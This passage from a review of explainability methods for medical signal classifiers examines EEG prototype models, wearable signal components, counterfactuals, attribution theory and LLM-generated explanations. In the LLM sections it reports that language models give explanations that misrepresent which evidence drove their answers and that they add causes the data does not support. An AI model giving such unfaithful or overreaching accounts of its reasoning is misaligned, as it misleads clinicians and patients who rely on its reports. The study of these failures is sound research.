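| 75% | 0.758 | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.659 |

All six differences between chosen and random steps were statistically significant. When the researchers also applied the test to the three comparison models, 10 of 12 comparisons were significant on the activity data and 6 of 12 on the sleep data. So the scores carry information about which hours and minutes are useful for the prediction.

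Two other results in the table are odd. On the activity data, removing the quarter of time steps that supposedly mattered least lowered the F1-score from 0.822 in the main experiment to 0.728, a much bigger change than the gap between chosen and random steps. Performance then recovered when three quarters of the steps were removed. Yu and colleagues attribute the recovery to the removal of noise, but it could also come from the zeros that replace the removed steps. An hour with no time at any activity level, not even sedentary, is unusual, and the model may respond to that. The pattern of zeros may even reveal the correct class, because the scores that decide which steps are kept are specific to a class. The test cannot separate these possibilities. It also measures agreement with the true labels, whereas a test of faithfulness would measure changes in the model's own output.

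In the masking test, Yu and colleagues compared their scores only with random choice, not with SHAP, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM or plain attention weights, so it is unclear whether the new formula identifies important steps better than the older methods do. They also did not show the explanations to clinicians, health researchers or wearers. They present charts for two adolescents, with importance plotted by time of day and intensity of activity. In one, 40 to 50 minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity at nine in the morning counts towards the healthy category. This is an association that the model learned from 206 adolescents, and the study did not test whether changing the activity would change anyone's weight, though a parent could easily read the chart as advice to exercise at nine.

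## Explanations by example, by change and in clinical terms

Even with an accurate heat map, the reader must work out what the model found in the highlighted part of the signal. Other methods give explanations in forms clinicians already use in their work, such as a comparison with an earlier case, a statement about heart rate, a "what if" question or a written note. These familiar forms are easier to read and to believe, but each method omits part of the model's computation.

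### ProtoPMed-EEG and its stored examples

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPMed-EEG, a neural network that sorts EEGs of intensive-care patients into six classes: seizure, four potentially harmful patterns of repeated discharges or slow rhythmic waves, and "other". The researchers trained and tested it on 50,697 fifty-second samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, with no patient in both the training and test sets. A group of 124 raters labelled the middle ten seconds of the samples. Two raters agreed on average only 52% of the time, so the researchers treated the label with the most votes as correct.

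The first part of the network comes from SPaRCNet, an existing black-box model for the same task. This part converts each ten-second piece of the recording into 255 numbers, so the five pieces together give a list of 1,275. This list is the latent vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 1,275 dimensions. When the network treats two recordings as alike, their arrows point in nearly the same direction.

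ProtoPMed-EEG compares the new arrow with those of 45 prototypes. The similarity to prototype j is

sⱼ = 64 × cos θⱼ

where θⱼ is the angle between the two arrows. The similarity is 64 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each class has five prototypes, and each of the 15 possible pairs of classes has one more, because many EEGs fall between two patterns. During training, the software regularly replaces every prototype with the closest real recording from a pool of 10,641 that had each received at least 20 expert votes. Each prototype is therefore an actual patient's EEG that a screen can show.

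The last step turns the similarities into class scores. The score for class c is

z(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ(c) × sⱼ

where the weight wⱼ(c) sets how strongly prototype j counts for or against the class. Training starts from a weight of 1 for a prototype's own class and −1 for every other class, and then adjusts these values. Suppose a recording has a similarity of 48 to a seizure prototype and 20 to a prototype of another pattern. With the starting weights, the two add 48 − 20 = 28 to the seizure score. The other 43 prototypes contribute in the same way, and the software converts the six totals into probabilities.

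The display follows the same steps. Beside the new EEG it shows three prototypes, each with the experts' votes, its similarity, its weight and the product of the two. Barnett and colleagues describe this explanation as "this EEG looks like that EEG" and claim perfect fidelity, because it uses the same numbers as the prediction. The numbers are the same, but the three products shown are only part of a sum over 45 prototypes. A larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that only the model's final steps are interpretable. A clinician can see that the network placed two EEGs close together, but has to guess whether it did so because of the height of the waves, the spacing of the peaks or something irrelevant that both recordings share.

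The design does not seem to have reduced accuracy. The table compares ProtoPMed-EEG with SPaRCNet on 35,740 test samples. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random sample from a class higher than a random sample from outside it. AUPRC summarises, across all thresholds, the share of cases found and the share of positive outputs that are correct, and it is usually low for rare classes. The last column comes from a check in which the researchers repeatedly resampled the 761 test patients at random.

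| Measure | ProtoPMed-EEG | SPaRCNet | Redraws in which ProtoPMed-EEG did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all classes | 0.91 | 0.89 | 77% |
| AUROC, seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 70% |
| AUPRC, all classes | 0.74 | 0.70 | 94% |
| AUPRC, seizure | 0.25 | 0.19 | 87% |

Barnett and colleagues report that ProtoPMed-EEG is significantly better than SPaRCNet whether they resample by recording or by patient. That claim looks too strong for resampling by patient, where none of the four figures reaches the customary 95%. Recordings from one patient resemble each other, so the 35,740 samples carry less information than they would if each came from a different patient. SPaRCNet's developers designed it for ten-second samples, and the other 40 seconds of each sample may account for some of the gain. It seems safer to conclude that the two models perform about equally well. On 1,500 samples from a second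 hospital, ProtoPMed-EEG had an AUROC of 0.85 and an AUPRC of 0.61.

### Closeness in latent space and likeness to a neurologist

A comparison with a stored EEG helps a clinician only if she can see the likeness too. Barnett and colleagues checked this indirectly by counting how many of each test sample's ten nearest neighbours had the same label. The average was 71% for ProtoPMed-EEG and 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures it fell to 31% for ProtoPMed-EEG and 23% for SPaRCNet, so even in ProtoPMed-EEG about seven of a seizure's ten nearest neighbours had a different label. The low seizure figures may partly reflect a shortage of seizures in the data. Two EEGs can also share a label without looking alike. One participant in the system's reader study said it was weakest at finding comparable EEGs.

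A more direct test exists for ProtoEEG-kNN, which Tang, Donnelly and colleagues presented in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* at the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical image computing. The model detects interictal epileptiform discharges, short bursts of abnormal activity between seizures that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. Eight specialists labelled each one-second segment and disagreed on 81% of the segments. In its final form, the model compares a new segment with all 12,411 training segments rather than with a small set of learned prototypes. It takes the ten most similar and averages the share of specialists who saw a discharge in each, so an average of 80% gives an output of 0.8.

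The model also measures similarity differently. For each of the 37 channels it combines closeness in latent space with three properties that experts had recommended: the range of the signal, its variance and its frequency content. It then adds up the channels, giving more weight to those in which an older model, SpikeNet, detects a discharge when every other channel is zero. (Zeroing 36 channels produces an EEG that no patient has, so these weights inherit the baseline problem of attribution methods.)

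Four neurologists and a clinical fellow then ranked four candidate matches by similarity to each of 100 EEGs with a clear discharge, without knowing where the candidates came from. Three candidates were the best matches from three models, one per model, and the fourth was a random segment with the same label.

| Source of the candidate | How often experts ranked it most similar | Accuracy of the model |
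|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% | 81.2% |
| Deep kNN, nearest neighbours in SpikeNet's latent space | 37.0% | 77.2% |
| Random segment with the same label | 10.4% | – |
| EEG-ProtoPNet, learned prototypes | 5.2% | 80.2% |

EEG-ProtoPNet's learned prototypes did worse than random segments, although the model was almost as accurate as the winner. It is an earlier version of ProtoEEG-kNN and measures similarity in the same way, but it uses a small set of prototypes instead of the full training set. The poor matches probably occur because so few examples cannot cover the many shapes and locations of these discharges. Such an explanation can be faithful, meaning that the model did use the prototype shown, even when a neurologist sees no resemblance between that prototype and the EEG being classified.

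This problem does not show up in accuracy. When Tang and colleagues removed both the channel weights and the three expert-chosen properties, accuracy stayed at 81.1% and AUROC rose slightly, from 0.876 to 0.885. They argue that these additions produce much closer matches, but they support this with example images and did not have the experts rank the reduced versions. The ranking also shows only which of four candidates looked most similar, and even the best may have looked rather different.

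### Splitting a wearable signal into named parts

Clinicians also describe a recording by its properties, such as a fast heart rate or rhythmic shaking, and concept methods explain a model's output in those terms. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then computes its output from them alone. Developers need training data with a label for every concept, and the model may lose accuracy because it can't use anything else in the signal. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) leaves the trained model unchanged. Developers collect examples of a concept and study how the network's internal activity responds to them. Good examples are hard to choose, however, and the method assumes that a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else in the network's latent space.

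Kuschel and colleagues cut the signal into parts that already have a meaning, so they need neither the concept labels nor the example sets. They call these parts Inherently Interpretable Components and define eleven for a wristband.

| Sensor | Components |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Average level; outlying movements; remaining activity |
| Heart rate | Average level; change from one beat interval to the next |
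| Skin conductance | Average level; slow change; rapid responses |
| Skin temperature | Average level; rises; falls |

The average levels are expressed as differences from the training data's average. As with frequency scores, the software must be able to reassemble the components into the original signal. This rules out some familiar clinical measures, such as a single figure for heart-rate variability, which can't be turned back into a heart-rate trace. The researchers therefore keep the whole series of changes between intervals.

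To score the components, the software gives each one a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. All the weights start at 1, and the software lowers them as far as it can while keeping the model's output nearly the same. In the experiments it minimises

(1/d) Σ wᵢ + 25 × max(0, |M(x_w) − M(x)| − 0.01)

where d is the number of components, M is the model, x is the original recording and x_w is the recording rebuilt from the weighted components. The first term pushes the weights down. The second is zero until the output has moved by more than 0.01, and then rises steeply. A component with a final weight of 0 is one that the output can do without.

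The first experiment was deliberately easy. Fourteen people wore the band while lying down and while stepping, and the researchers left out acceleration data, which alone can separate the two states. A neural network trained on the raw signals classified 99.0% of 30-second windows correctly. A network given only summary statistics and explained with SHAP reached 95.4%, and a linear model on averaged components reached 81.1%. Average heart rate had the largest weight, 0.52, followed by skin conductance at 0.14. Removing the highest-scoring component from each window changed 51.2% of the outputs, reducing the classifier to roughly chance performance. Removing the components with negligible weights changed 0.2% of the outputs.

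Seizure detection was harder. The model on raw signals reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the summary statistics and 63.6% for the linear model. Outlying movements had the largest average weight (0.42), followed by average heart rate (0.34) and average skin conductance (0.26). This fits what doctors know of these seizures, which involve shaking, a racing heart and sweating. Removing the top component changed only 9.7% of the outputs, removing the top six changed 38.2%, and removing the components that the method rated unimportant changed none.

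That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the method searches for components whose removal doesn't change the output. Like occlusion, the search also has trouble with overlapping evidence. If the shaking and the heart rate are each enough for the model to detect a seizure, the software can lower one weight to zero and keep the other. A clinician might then conclude that the model ignored the heart rate, when the heart rate was only redundant. Such overlap could also explain why removing the top component changed so few outputs.

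Kuschel and colleagues show two seizure alerts in detail, one correct and one false. In the correct alert, the heart rate was above 100 and the arm moved violently, and the explanation listed average heart rate, heart-rate variability, outlying movements and activity. In the false alert, the heart rate rose from 95 to 112 with some bursts of movement, and the explanation listed the same components, except that the average acceleration level replaced activity. Both explanations may well describe the model correctly, but they give a nurse very little to tell the false alert from the real one. She would learn more if they gave the size of the movements instead of just naming them.

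For a developer, the components seem more useful. Average skin temperature had a weight of 0.13 in the seizure model, although temperature is not an established sign of seizures in wearable data. The researchers suspect a flaw in the data, perhaps because patients on the monitoring ward sometimes have their wrists under a blanket. They also warn that developers who define only the components they expect to matter will confirm their expectations, so they recommend including some that seem irrelevant.

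### Counterfactuals and impossible movements

A counterfactual method alters the signal until the output flips and tries to alter it as little as possible. Most versions search for a changed signal x′ that minimises a sum such as

ℓ(f(x′), c′) + λ₁ D(x, x′) + λ₂ S(x, x′) + λ₃ P(x′)

The term ℓ is large when the model f does not return the desired class c′. D measures how far the signal has moved from the original x, S counts how many points or separate stretches have changed, and P penalizes signals that look unrealistic. The developer chooses the λ values, which set the weight of each goal.

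Without the last two terms, the search tends to find tiny changes scattered over the whole recording, which can flip the output but don't help a reader understand the decision. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for time series, reports that many methods therefore change a few continuous segments or one key pattern. For the realism penalty, *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) compares the changed signal with real examples of the desired class. It uses soft dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time so that two walks at different speeds can match. The paper then evaluates realism using a closely related distance to real examples, so a good score is partly a result of optimising for a similar measure.

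*ConceptCF* (2026) applies the idea to components of a signal instead of single time points, and demonstrates it on a motion recording of a person walking. The explanation is that the model would have predicted "Sit" if the component called "Scale" had been different. A user can grasp this more easily than a list of changed accelerometer readings. Compared with three earlier methods on five datasets, *ConceptCF* ranked first for keeping changes small and few. It ranked second for realism, behind Glacier, which makes its changes in the latent space of another neural network.

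A changed signal can flip the model's output and still be physically impossible. Suppose a motionless accelerometer registers 1 g of gravity entirely on its vertical axis, and the search raises one horizontal axis from 0 to 0.5 g without changing the others. The total is now √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 g, which no motionless sensor can record. A real tilt would have lowered the vertical reading at the same time. In an ECG, lead II always equals the sum of leads I and III, so changing lead I alone produces a signal that no electrodes could record. In depth-camera data, moving the wrist without the elbow can lengthen the forearm.

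Changes to a trace also have to be consistent over time. Shrinking the swings of a walking trace may be enough for a model to return "Sit", but the trace keeps the regular rhythm of steps, which sitting doesn't produce. The edited trace shows that the model depends heavily on the size of the movement, but not what the sensor would have recorded if the wearer had been sitting.

Counterfactuals that change fewer points are often less realistic. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) found that as its search put more emphasis on changing few points, it spread the changes more independently across channels, and the results looked less like real data. The method therefore returns a range of counterfactuals and lets the user choose. This makes the trade-off visible, but two clinicians can come away with different explanations of the same output. *GenFacts* (2025) argues that counterfactuals with few changes are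 not necessarily useful when a recording has several channels. It generates whole realistic signals instead, and received the highest interpretability ratings in its own study with human raters. However, when a signal differs everywhere from the original, users can no longer tell from it which changes mattered.

Counterfactuals also sound like advice, which is one reason researchers have tried them with rehabilitation therapists. "The score would have been higher if the knee had bent further" describes how the model behaves, but whether the patient should bend the knee further depends on the patient's condition and on whether the model scores the exercise properly.

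### Text written by a language model

A large language model (LLM) can turn sensor data into a written explanation. *An LLM-Powered Agent for Physiological Data Analysis* (2025) distinguishes systems by whether they give the LLM the raw numbers, features extracted by other software, or a plot of the signal. Raw recordings can contain millions of values, which often exceed what an LLM can take in and lead to poor results.

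Developers who want to explain a classifier can pass its attribution scores to an LLM. *TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that recognise activities from body-worn motion sensors. It first trains a classifier and scores its inputs with both integrated gradients and SHAP. It then multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so that a region ranks high only if both methods agree that it matters. For each top region, the software writes a short record with the sensor channel, the approximate time and the score's strength. A large "teacher" LLM builds an argument from these records. Observations such as "periodic arm acceleration" support inferences such as "rhythmic arm swings", which support an overall summary and finally the activity. Every statement lists the ones it rests on. A smaller "student" LLM learns to produce the label and the whole argument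 directly from the sensor data.

After training, the student works without the classifier or any attributions. The text a user reads therefore does not explain the classifier, even though the classifier's attributions shaped the training examples. The student produces the argument and the label together, and nothing in the design ensures that it reached the label through the steps it writes down. This is a known weakness of LLMs. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found that LLMs' explanations of their answers to medical questions could misrepresent which evidence had influenced the answers.

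Unsupported claims can enter this pipeline at several points. The software makes all attribution scores non-negative before combining them, so the records can't mark a region as evidence against the activity. As Rastogi and colleagues describe them, the records also contain the location and strength of a region but not the shape of the signal there. If so, a word like "periodic" may come from the teacher's general knowledge of walking. Pourghasem (2025) ran into this problem with activity data in a master's thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, and had to add detailed rules to the prompt. The student's text can also include observations that the recording doesn't support. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a text that correctly identifies walking but cites rhythmic arm movements that aren't in the recording.

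To test how much the attributions matter, they retrained the student with shuffled attributions and with none. An LLM judge compared the student's statements with the teacher's on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attributions used in training | Accuracy of the activity label | Match of observations | Match of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | 84.4% | 21.5 | 76.1 |
| Shuffled | 82.2% | 8.7 | 73.6 |
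| None | 80.7% | 0.0 | 46.6 |

Shuffling the attributions more than halved the match score for the observations but barely affected the score for the summaries. The student can evidently write a suitable summary even after training on evidence that pointed to the wrong parts of the signal, so the summary seems to depend mostly on the activity the student has recognised. The scoring also favours the full version, because the teacher's texts were based on the attributions. Rastogi and colleagues addressed this with a blind comparison, in which five annotators preferred the full version to the one without attributions in 82.4% of judgments. They don't report the same comparison for shuffled attributions, which would have shown whether people notice when the evidence is wrong.

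Five experts also rated how well the sensor data supported the texts, giving an average of 4.15 out of 5. The low match of 21.5 for observations is partly due to strict scoring, since several different observations can support the same activity. But the results for wrong labels are worrying, because the user gets observations of similar quality and a summary that supports the wrong activity. Averaged over four LLM judges, the observations matched the teacher's about as well when the label was wrong (26.3) as when it was right (30.8), while the match of the summaries fell from 88.7 to 14.8. A large fall was inevitable, since a summary that supports the wrong activity can't match one that supports the right one.

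Some errors in such texts are easy to catch automatically. *Peak-Detector* (2026), which uses an LLM to find peaks in physiological signals, distinguishes texts whose times, amplitudes or intervals contradict the input from texts whose diagnostic reasoning has no support. Software can check the numbers against the recording, but judging the reasoning takes medical knowledge. Standard scores for text quality help little with either. When Rastogi and colleagues replaced the sensor names in their reference texts with wrong ones, BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, fell by only 0.49 points out of 100. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) used fixed rules to list the abnormal readings in patients' data and checked the summaries against the list. This exposed omissions and fabrications that the usual scores had largely missed.

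Claims about causes are the hardest to check. Many health apps have no classifier to explain, and the user wants to know why last night's sleep was poor. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 14,922 LLM explanations of days on which a student slept less, moved less or felt worse than usual. They looked for epistemic overreach, their term for an explanation that implies more than the data can justify. Their checklist of 16 yes-or-no questions covers unsupported causes, ignored gaps in the data, excessive certainty, timing errors and diagnoses. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". An LLM answered the questions for the full set, and two of the researchers checked the checklist on 100 explanations. They agreed on whether there was any overreach in 75% of cases, so the scores are approximate.

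The three LLMs usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, that nothing in the data supported. Prompting them for a cause may have encouraged this. Zhu and colleagues counted a day as unusual if it was at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average, which is true of about one day in six in a bell-shaped distribution, so many of these days may have been ordinary variation with no particular cause.

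Giving the LLMs more data did not consistently reduce overreach. The researchers started with activity, sleep and mood, then added phone use and social contact, and then the academic calendar or location. An exam in the calendar gives the LLM another plausible cause for a bad night, but no evidence that the exam was the cause. Explicit instructions to stay within the data, mention what was missing and separate observation from inference reduced overreach by different amounts for different LLMs, but did not eliminate it. All three LLMs were small, and larger models may follow such instructions better.

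## What theory says an explanation can show

A language model's text is not guaranteed to match a classifier's computation. SHAP and integrated gradients do have guarantees, because they satisfy axioms, which are rules that a fair division of credit should obey. But users can conclude less from these guarantees than they might think.

### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley values satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that this axiom is called "efficiency" when people share costs or gains. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any input that never affects the output. Symmetry gives equal scores to two inputs that always contribute equally. Linearity means that if a device averages the outputs of two networks, the scores for the combined output are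 the average of the two networks' scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) considers linearity desirable when several models vote.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the completeness axiom gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.30 accounts for 0.30 units of the difference between the baseline output and the actual output.

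Only the Shapley formula satisfies all four axioms, but only after someone has decided what the model returns when a feature is missing. Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, but can give different scores. In the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gave the second input a score of zero, whereas the Shapley values were 0.5 each.

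The model depends on the second input even though that input scores zero. If the input drops from 3 to 0.5, the output falls from 1 to 0.5. The dummy axiom guarantees that an irrelevant input scores zero, but not that an input scoring zero is irrelevant. A developer who wants to know whether an arrhythmia detector ignores electrode noise needs the latter guarantee, which no axiom provides.

Completeness has a similar gap. Suppose two hypothetical models compute an atrial fibrillation (AF) score from a single input, the irregularity of the heartbeat.

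| Irregularity | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 (the patient) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Sundararajan and colleagues note that when the input and the baseline differ in only one variable, completeness requires attributing the whole difference in output to that variable. Irregularity therefore scores 0.60 in both models, so a doctor can't tell from the score whether a slightly more irregular heartbeat would raise the output, as in model A, or lower it, as in model B.

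### When scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. In their setting, a user tries to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour from the scores.

The two models above show how the proof works. Suppose that whenever the doctor sees 0.60, she answers "the output would rise" with probability p. She is right about model A with probability p and right about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she had tossed a coin without looking at the score. The theorem extends this result to complicated models, where no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better total.

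Linearity extends the argument from one input to many. We can change any detector by adding a small component that depends on a single input. This component can be zero at both the patient's recording and the baseline but rise or fall steeply near the recording. SHAP and integrated gradients then give exactly the same scores as before, although the detector now reacts differently to small changes in the patient's signal.

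The result requires models flexible enough to behave one way near the recording and another way elsewhere, as neural networks easily can. The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, because otherwise completeness would give some information about the model's behavior in that range.

This worst-case result shows that the scores can fail completely, but not that they do so for a typical trained network, which may behave much more smoothly than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on eight tabular and image datasets, but none contained body signals, so how often the failure occurs in ECG or EEG models remains unknown.

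The theorem does not apply to some questions. In a linear model, the effect of a change is the same everywhere, so a score divided by the distance from the baseline gives the effect directly. For very small changes, the plain gradient measures the effect. For larger changes, a developer can make the change and run the model again. If she wants to know whether the detector would still report AF with evenly spaced beats, she can even out the beats and look at the output. This takes one or more runs per question, and the altered signal has to be realistic, but she doesn't have to infer the answer from scores computed for another purpose.

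Another limit applies when inputs carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring ECG leads often do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally good detectors may rely on different leads, and correct scores for each will then rank the leads differently. A developer can report each model's ranking, keep one ranking that is wrong for some of the models, or leave the two leads unranked. According to the preprint, the feature SHAP ranked first was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a hospital, a software update could therefore move the highlighting from one lead to another without any change in accuracy or in the patient.

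### Five premises between an explanation and a caught error

Users rarely ask how an output divides among the inputs. A doctor wants to know whether the alert is wrong. The argument that an explanation helps her find out rests on five premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model's computation.
2. The model's error leaves a visible trace in the explanation.
3. The user can read the explanation.
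4. The user has an independent standard to compare it with, such as her own knowledge of ECGs.
5. The user acts on the mismatch.

All five must hold for the same alert. If each held in 80% of the cases where the previous ones did, the explanation would expose only about a third of the errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides a formal basis for the need for an independent standard. Software computes an explanation from the model alone, so once the user has seen the recording and the output, the explanation adds no information about the true diagnosis. It can help her predict what the model will do, but she cannot use it to spot an error without knowledge of the task. The paper gives the example of an alien who knows no human language and sees the word "basketball" highlighted in an article that a model has labelled "sports".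 The alien learns that the model connects the two but cannot tell whether the label is right, so its best course is to accept every output.

The proof assumes that the model's output is already the best it can produce, so the explanation contains no further clue to the model's errors. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heat map, which highlights punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong, breaks this assumption. The theorem also covers single cases, not what people learn from many. Still, it seems a fair description of the situation of a wearer who gets one alert and no feedback.

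According to Chen and colleagues, a user can apply her knowledge to an explanation in two ways. She can judge relevance (whether the model used the right information) or mechanism (whether it used that information in the right way). Two hypothetical false AF alerts illustrate why the difference matters. Their causes, noise and irregularities such as premature beats, also caused most of the false alerts in the study of Samsung watches described earlier.

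In one recording, the wearer's finger slipped on the electrode of his watch, leaving ten seconds of jagged noise over a normal heart rhythm. The heat map highlights the noise. If the map is faithful, a doctor can catch the error, because she recognises electrode noise and knows that it contains no evidence of AF. She learns that the alert lacks support, but the patient may still have AF, so repeating the ECG, which takes 30 seconds, is better than dismissing the alert.

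In the other recording, the patient has a normal rhythm with several premature contractions, which are extra beats that arrive early and are often followed by a pause. The model misclassifies the uneven spacing as AF, and the heat map highlights the irregular beats, as it would in a patient with real AF. Even if the map is perfectly faithful, and the doctor reads it correctly and knows exactly what AF looks like, the map doesn't reveal the error. The argument fails at the second premise, and a better-drawn map or more training would not fix it.

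The trace contains evidence against this alert. The ordinary beats have P waves, and the rhythm is regular between the early beats. A cardiologist can see both without the heat map. The heat map might draw her attention to the right part of the strip, but it might also reassure her that the alert is right, since it marks what she would expect to see in AF.

The heat map lets the doctor judge whether the model used relevant parts of the recording, and the irregular beats are relevant. It doesn't show her how the model uses them, so she can't see that it mistakenly counts irregular spacing as AF even when P waves are present. Another kind of explanation could reveal this by using software to remove P waves from normal recordings and restore them in others. If the output never changed, the doctor would learn that the model ignores P waves, and she would know to check for them herself whenever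 the watch reports AF.

An untrained wearer is in a weaker position even with the noisy recording, because he may not be able to tell noise from a diseased heartbeat, although he might remember moving his hand. The last premise can also fail for a doctor who has seen the mismatch. Overruling an alert about stroke risk takes some confidence, so she may order the follow-up test anyway.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

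*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most research pursues the wrong goal for single decisions. Explanations usually describe how the model reached its answer, but Fok and Weld claim that explanations help only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify.

The main example is a maze. A model predicts that there is a way through, and the user has to decide whether to accept the prediction. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself or trust the model blindly. If the model draws the path, she can check it in a few seconds. Even 90% of the path would probably save enough effort to be useful. A complete path can confirm that there is a way through, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is no other way. The path's usefulness also depends on the question. If the user has to decide which of three exits is nearest, a path to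 the recommended exit is little use without the paths to the other two.

To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and models together did better than either alone. The other 24 provide no clear evidence that explanations improved joint performance in this way. The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and none of the tasks involved reading a signal trace.

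For body signals, the theory suggests that the benefit of an explanation depends on the length of the recording. A cardiologist can read a 30-second ECG strip almost as quickly as its explanation, so the explanation saves little work. In a 24-hour EEG, if the software marks the 40 seconds in which it found a seizure, the neurologist can check those 40 seconds instead of searching the whole day. If the software reports no seizure, it has nothing to mark, and checking the answer takes as long as it would without an explanation. Fall-risk scores are even harder to check, because no one can verify today whether a patient will fall next year, however clear the reasons for the score are.

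Faithfulness matters less on this view than in the five-premise argument. If a display marks where P waves should be in an AF alert, the cardiologist can check whether they are there, and this helps even if the model never used P waves. In the alert with premature contractions, she would find P waves and reject the alert. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a model's strengths and weaknesses over time, and that developers may need them for debugging.

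They also identify two reasons why exposing a model's reasoning often fails to help. The model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the premature contractions, or right for a bad one. For example, if a patient has AF but the heat map highlights noise in the recording, a faithful explanation can lead a doctor to reject a correct alert. A doctor who avoids this mistake still has to read the ECG from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

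### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Developers could build models that do not need separate explanations, rather than trying to improve the explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know in which cases.

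Rudin adds that even perfect agreement on outputs would not be enough, because a second model can reach the same outputs in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model might reproduce a seizure detector's alerts from heart rate while the detector itself responds to movement.

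Another weakness of heat maps, in her view, is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical. Adding an explanation to a black box also gives developers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

Her alternative depends on interpretable models being accurate enough. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and reports that a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending in a Florida county as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report the accuracy of the best interpretable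 model.

Much of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, which differ from raw signals. ProtoPMed-EEG, the model that compares an EEG with stored examples, was about as accurate as its black-box counterpart, but only its last steps are readable. On Kuschel and colleagues' wristband data, a fully readable linear model was far less accurate than the neural network. Rudin's milder proposal would at least make such gaps public. In *Justifiability and AI*, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what people should do if post hoc explanations don't work and interpretable models don't scale.

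Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that a false assumption does not in itself make an explanation bad. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, yet it still explains how gases behave. Sullivan uses an account of idealisation on which a distortion is harmless if it affects only things that make no difference to the result. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between gas particles hardly matter. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, which shifted the blame from roads to farms. An explanation of an ECG model could likewise simplify a great deal, as long as it kept the factors that determined the output.

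This is a good answer to the claim that any simplification disqualifies an explanation, but Sullivan finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail her test.

Rudin's argument also fits LIME better than occlusion. LIME builds a second model, which can disagree with the original, while occlusion tests the original directly. If covering one second of an ECG lowers the model's output, that is a fact about the model, though a small one. The risk is that a reader concludes too much from it, for example that the covered second contains the arrhythmia.

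### Explanations for a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make a narrower objection than Rudin. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people expect from them. A user often can't judge whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, and relies on unsupported intuition instead. They see more use for explanations in studying how a model behaves in general. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) argues that, because many approved devices use black-box models, regulators who required explanations would in practice be requiring post hoc ones.

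Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the objection mostly applies to data such as images, whose individual pixels have no meaning of their own. A doctor who sees a kidney highlighted cannot know whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. If the model singles out a patient's glucose level, which does have a meaning, the doctor can consider whether that is sensible.

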